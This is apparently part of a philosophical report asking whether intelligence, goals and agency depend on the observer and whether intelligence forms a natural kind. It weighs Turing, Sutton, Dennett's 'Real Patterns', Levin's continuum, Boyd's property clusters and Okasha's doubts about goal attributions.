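A property can come in degrees without depending on the observer, as height does. A woman who is 170 centimetres tall has that height whoever measures her. Her height isn't a matter of opinion, even though the word "tall" has borderline cases and shifts with the comparison, since a tall jockey may be a short basketball player.

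Something can also depend on the observer and still be a fact. If somebody holds one hand in iced water and the other in hot water, then puts both into a bowl of lukewarm water, it feels warm to the first hand and cool to the second. Anybody can repeat the experiment and get the same result. Some things, such as Hamlet's blood group, neither come in degrees nor depend on an observer, yet there is no fact about them.

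### Turing on the observer's state of mind

In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, the mathematician Alan Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept". He wrote that how far we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. We are little tempted to see intelligence in something if we can explain and predict its behaviour, or if we see little plan in it. One person might therefore think a machine intelligent while another, who had worked out its rules, did not.

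Turing described an idealised version of an experiment he had done. One person plays chess by following a program's written rules by hand, and another plays in the ordinary way. A third person plays against both and may find it hard to tell which is which. Turing's 1950 imitation game replaced chess with conversation.

OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, gives three readings of that later test. On the behaviourist reading, thinking is just behaving as if one thinks. On the inductive reading, success is evidence that the machine imitates or duplicates what matters in a human brain. On the response-dependence reading, a machine thinks if people in the game react to it as a thinker. This would make intelligence like colour, on the view that a tomato is red because it looks red to people with normal sight in daylight. Intelligence would not become a matter of taste, because a person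 could still be wrong about it, as a colour-blind person can be wrong about the tomato. Turing thought it absurd to settle whether machines can think by an opinion poll.

His 1948 remark, however, is about what people *regard* as intelligent, and they may be wrong. People can also lose the temptation to call something intelligent without finding out that it isn't. If a neuroscientist could predict every move a child makes while doing a jigsaw, for example, the child would still be just as good at jigsaws.

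### Outcomes and mechanisms

The AI researcher Richard Sutton makes goals depend on the observer. *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* (Sutton, 2020) keeps McCarthy's wording but adds that a goal-achieving system is one "more usefully understood in terms of outcomes than in terms of mechanisms". A thermostat therefore has a goal for a householder, who does best to think of it as keeping the temperature steady, but not for a repairer, who has to think about the sensor, the switch and the wiring. *The Definition of Intelligence* (Sutton, 2016) treats a chess program in the same way. A weak player does best to assume that the program is trying to checkmate him, but the person who wrote it may predict it better, and beat it, by knowing how it works.

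Goals in this sense depend on the job a person is doing, not on anyone's whim. A repairer thinks about a thermostat's wiring when she fixes it, but she would agree that this is a poor way to choose a temperature at home.

That causes trouble when the system is a person. A surgeon replacing a man's hip thinks of him during the operation as bone and muscle, but it would be odd to conclude that, for the surgeon, the man has no goals. Sutton could answer that the man has goals because outcomes are the best guide to most of what he does, regardless of what the surgeon needs to know. But if that answer means a system has a goal whenever outcomes are more useful for some purpose, the thermostat has one too. Sutton may accept this, because he lists thermostats with people, chess programs and corporations as things that achieve goals to various degrees. Sutton (2023) has since described intelligence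 as the "domain-independent" part of the ability to achieve goals, which would leave a thermostat with little or no intelligence.

In 2001 Sutton used a test from the psychologist William James that relies much less on the observer. An air bubble that rises through water into an upside-down jar stays there, while a frog in the same jar keeps trying until it finds a way round the rim. James took this plasticity, the pursuit of a fixed end by varying means, as the mark of a mind. Whether the frog gets out doesn't depend on what an onlooker wants to know.

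### Does needing a frame make the choice arbitrary?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) goes further than Sutton. It divides Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's account of agency into four properties and argues that nobody can tell whether a system has any of them without first making a choice. It calls a full set of such choices a reference frame.

| Property | What an observer has to choose | Example |
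|---|---|---|
| A boundary | Where the system ends | A stick may or may not count as part of the person who holds it |
| Being the source of its actions | Which causes to consider | A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it |
| Having a goal | Which goals are meaningful | A broken thermostat that always sets 20 °C fits the goal of setting 20 °C |
| Adapting | Which changes count | A fixed rule can give different outputs for different inputs |

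They conclude that agency is relative to commitments whose choice is "arbitrary". Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

The weak step in the argument is the inference that because a frame is needed, the choice of frame is arbitrary. Speed also needs a frame. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the platform, and both are facts. A police officer has a reason to measure a car's speed relative to the road, because the people the car might hit are standing beside it. Some facts are also the same in every frame, such as whether two trains collide.

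Some of the disagreement between frames is also only about words. When the room cools, a thermostat changes its output but not its rule. Anyone who accepts this knows everything relevant about the case and has only to decide which kind of change to call "adaptation". That choice doesn't change what the thermostat does, just as calling the jockey tall doesn't change his height.

Goals are harder, since a reward that is always zero fits any behaviour. But such a reward predicts nothing, which is a good reason to reject a frame that relies on it. Abel and colleagues allow that one might choose frames by how well they predict or explain, though they don't commit to this. A frame chosen that way would surely count a person, but not a rock, as an agent. To show that there is no fact of the matter about whether a system is an agent, one would need two frames that predict and explain equally well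 but disagree about it. That seems unlikely for a person, but less so for a market, whose behaviour fits several goals about equally well.

### Dennett's "Real Patterns"

Dennett discussed such ties in "Real Patterns" (1991), an article about what it takes for a pattern to exist. He used pictures made of 900 dots. He started each picture as five black squares with white gaps between them, then changed some of the dots at random.

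Recording such a picture dot by dot takes 900 binary digits. If only 9 dots are wrong, one can instead describe the five squares in a few words and list the exceptions. Ten digits are enough to identify any one dot, so the list takes 90 digits, and the whole description is far shorter than 900 digits. If each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, the squares don't help shorten the record. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than the dot-by-dot record. The squares in the picture with 9 wrong dots meet this test even if nobody has noticed them.

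Two people can also find different patterns in the same data. One may use a simple pattern and accept many exceptions, while the other uses a more complicated pattern with fewer. Both could make money by betting on what comes next. Dennett thought there might be no deeper fact about which of them had found the right pattern. Similarly, he thought two good interpreters of the same person might disagree about some of her beliefs, with no deeper fact to settle which was right.

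This position falls between the view that goals exist independently of observers and the view that observers invent them. Observers choose which patterns to use, but only from those that exist in the world. There is no fact of the matter only when two descriptions fit equally well, and the fact that this happens in some cases doesn't show that it happens in all of them.

Dennett's test is easy to pass, though, and a pattern can be real without being a goal. A marble's path in a bowl passes the test, but describing what the marble wants adds nothing to an equally short rule about rolling to low points.

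### Levin's continuum

In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), the biologist Michael Levin places systems on a single scale according to how they can be influenced. To change what a mechanical clock does, somebody has to alter its parts. A thermostat's owner can change what it does by turning a dial, without knowing how it works. A trainer can change a dog's behaviour with rewards, and one person can change another's with a good argument. Levin holds that experiments, not armchair reasoning, should decide where a system belongs on the scale.

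A ball in a bowl ranks with the clock, because the only way to change its resting place is to reshape the bowl. It still has a place on the scale, and Levin is sympathetic to the idea that nothing scores exactly zero. Critics object that a scale with no zero excludes nothing. The same is true in practice of temperature, since no object reaches absolute zero, but doctors can still call 39 °C a fever. They choose that threshold because of what high temperatures do to the body. Users of Levin's scale would need a similar reason to set a threshold. Without one, they could ask only how intelligent something is, not whether it is intelligent.

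More seriously, the scale may measure several things at once. A user can change a language model's answer by pointing out a mistake in its reasoning, which puts the model near people on the scale. Nobody can argue with a crow, so the crow ranks lower, although it may be much better at getting food out of an awkward container. A high rank therefore depends on skill with language as well as intelligence. Markets are even harder to place. Governments can influence a market with taxes and subsidies, which are a little like rewards, but an argument can move it only by persuading its traders.

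### Kinds as clusters

The philosopher Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds allows membership in a kind to be a matter of degree. Gold is the traditional example of a natural kind. Every gold atom has 79 protons, so a chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample knows the melting point of the rest. Things that weigh three kilograms are not a natural kind, because a person can't learn anything about a three-kilogram bag of flour by studying a three-kilogram cat.

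Tigers have no equivalent of gold's 79 protons. Some lack stripes, and some have lost a leg. Boyd argued that a kind can be a cluster of properties that some mechanism tends to keep together. In tigers, the mechanisms include shared ancestry, interbreeding and a common pattern of growth. No single property is essential, and a hybrid of a tiger and a lion can be a borderline case. The kind is still real, because a vet who learns how a drug affects some tigers can make a good guess about how it will affect others.

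Cameron Buckner, another philosopher, applied this to cognition in *A Property Cluster Theory of Cognition* (2015). He took his cluster from the tests that comparative psychologists use to decide whether an animal's behaviour comes from cognition or from something simpler, such as whether the animal uses what it has learned flexibly and takes account of context. Buckner proposed that cognition is the kind of process that produces this cluster, and not by accident. A slime mold that shows one or two of the properties would be a doubtful case, and researchers could then test it for the others. Unlike one-sentence definitions of intelligence, his theory doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which property is essential.

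Figdor thinks psychological words apply more widely. She warned that a shared mathematical model doesn't show that a bacterium and an animal are related, but she argues in *Pieces of Mind* (2018) that such models can still give us reason to use the same word literally for both. Researchers have found that a model of human decisions, in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, also fits fruit flies choosing between two concentrations of an odour. On Figdor's view, "decide" then means the same for the fly as for the person, and human decisions have no special role in defining the word.

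This is a good reason not to assume that "decide" is a metaphor whenever a biologist uses it. It is less useful for understanding intelligence. Processes that build up evidence to a threshold may well form a natural kind, but that kind would include bee swarms and some very simple electronic circuits, and knowing that a system belongs to it wouldn't tell us whether the system can learn or plan.

### Okasha's doubts about goals

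If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, it matters whether goal-directed things form a natural kind. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, doubts that they do. Biologists and philosophers have called many processes goal-directed, including a tadpole's growth into a frog, a salamander's regrowth of a lost limb and a salmon's return to the stream where it hatched. Each reliably reaches an end point despite disturbances. But findings about one member of a natural kind are supposed to carry over to the others, and these processes have quite different explanations, so understanding one tells us nothing about how the others work.

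Okasha suggests that the processes may have in common only the reaction they produce in us. Psychologists have evidence that people see purpose where there is none, starting from an early age, and scientists may do this too. He thinks the best candidate for a real kind is systems that contain a representation of their goal that helps bring the goal about. That would include people and some animals, but it is doubtful that it would include a growing tadpole, because the tadpole's genes would have to represent the adult frog.

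Okasha thinks that explanations in terms of beliefs and desires are probably true of some animals, so he doesn't dismiss all talk of animal goals as projection. Scrub jays, for example, delay hiding food while another bird is watching, and some researchers argue that only beliefs and desires explain this well. But behavior that looks planned may have a simpler explanation. *Portia* spiders scan the ground as if planning a route, then take long detours to reach their prey, even losing sight of it on the way. Experiments suggest that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view. The two cases differ in what happens inside the animals, and borderline cases between them don't remove that difference.

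Okasha treats the as-if goals of evolutionary biology separately. A biologist may say that a honeybee destroys other workers' eggs because she wants the queen's offspring to survive, without supposing that the bee wants anything. Such talk relies on the common purpose that Okasha finds in most organisms' traits, and it misleads where that purpose breaks down. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass each evening and clamp itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The climb helps the parasite complete its life cycle and is likely to kill the ant, so a biologist who treated the ant as a single agent would misunderstand its behavior. Okasha, much like Dennett, finds "a real pattern in nature" in as-if goals, but the pattern concerns how evolution has shaped the organism rather than what the organism represents.

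### What would show that intelligence is a kind?

On Boyd's account, evidence that intelligence is a natural kind would be abilities that tend to occur together and a mechanism that explains why. The general factor *g* in people's test scores is some evidence of such a cluster in humans. A similar cluster may exist across species. Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland reported in 2011 that primate species with more recorded cases of innovation also tended to have more cases of tool use, social learning and deception, after allowing for how much researchers had studied each species.

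However, abilities can go together for uninteresting reasons. People live longer in countries with more telephones, because rich countries have more of both telephones and hospitals. One AI system may outscore another on every test only because the company that built it spent more on training. The evidence that intelligence is a natural kind would be stronger if improving one ability also improved others that nobody had trained, and if this happened in animals and in machines built in different ways.

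One promising candidate for a shared mechanism is learning from errors in predicting reward. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that some dopamine neurons in monkeys fire roughly in proportion to this error, which also drives the learning rule in Butlin's account of goals. The neurons fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it fails to arrive. Engineers had developed such rules for machines, and the rules then helped researchers explain how brains learn. If intelligence is a natural kind, what we learn about one intelligent system should carry over to others in this way. But a system can learn from reward like this and still be extremely narrow in what it can do.

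Among the systems in this report, the abilities occur separately more often than together. A chess engine looks many moves ahead but only plays chess, for example, while natural selection solves many kinds of problems without looking ahead. This counts against a single natural kind that covers all these systems. There could still be a narrower kind, perhaps among animals with complex brains. Whether AI systems belong to it depends on how far findings about animals also hold for them.

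The word "intelligence" could also cover two natural kinds, as "jade" does. The minerals jadeite and nephrite are both called jade because they look alike and serve the same purposes, but they differ in chemistry, so a chemist can't learn the composition of nephrite by analysing jadeite.
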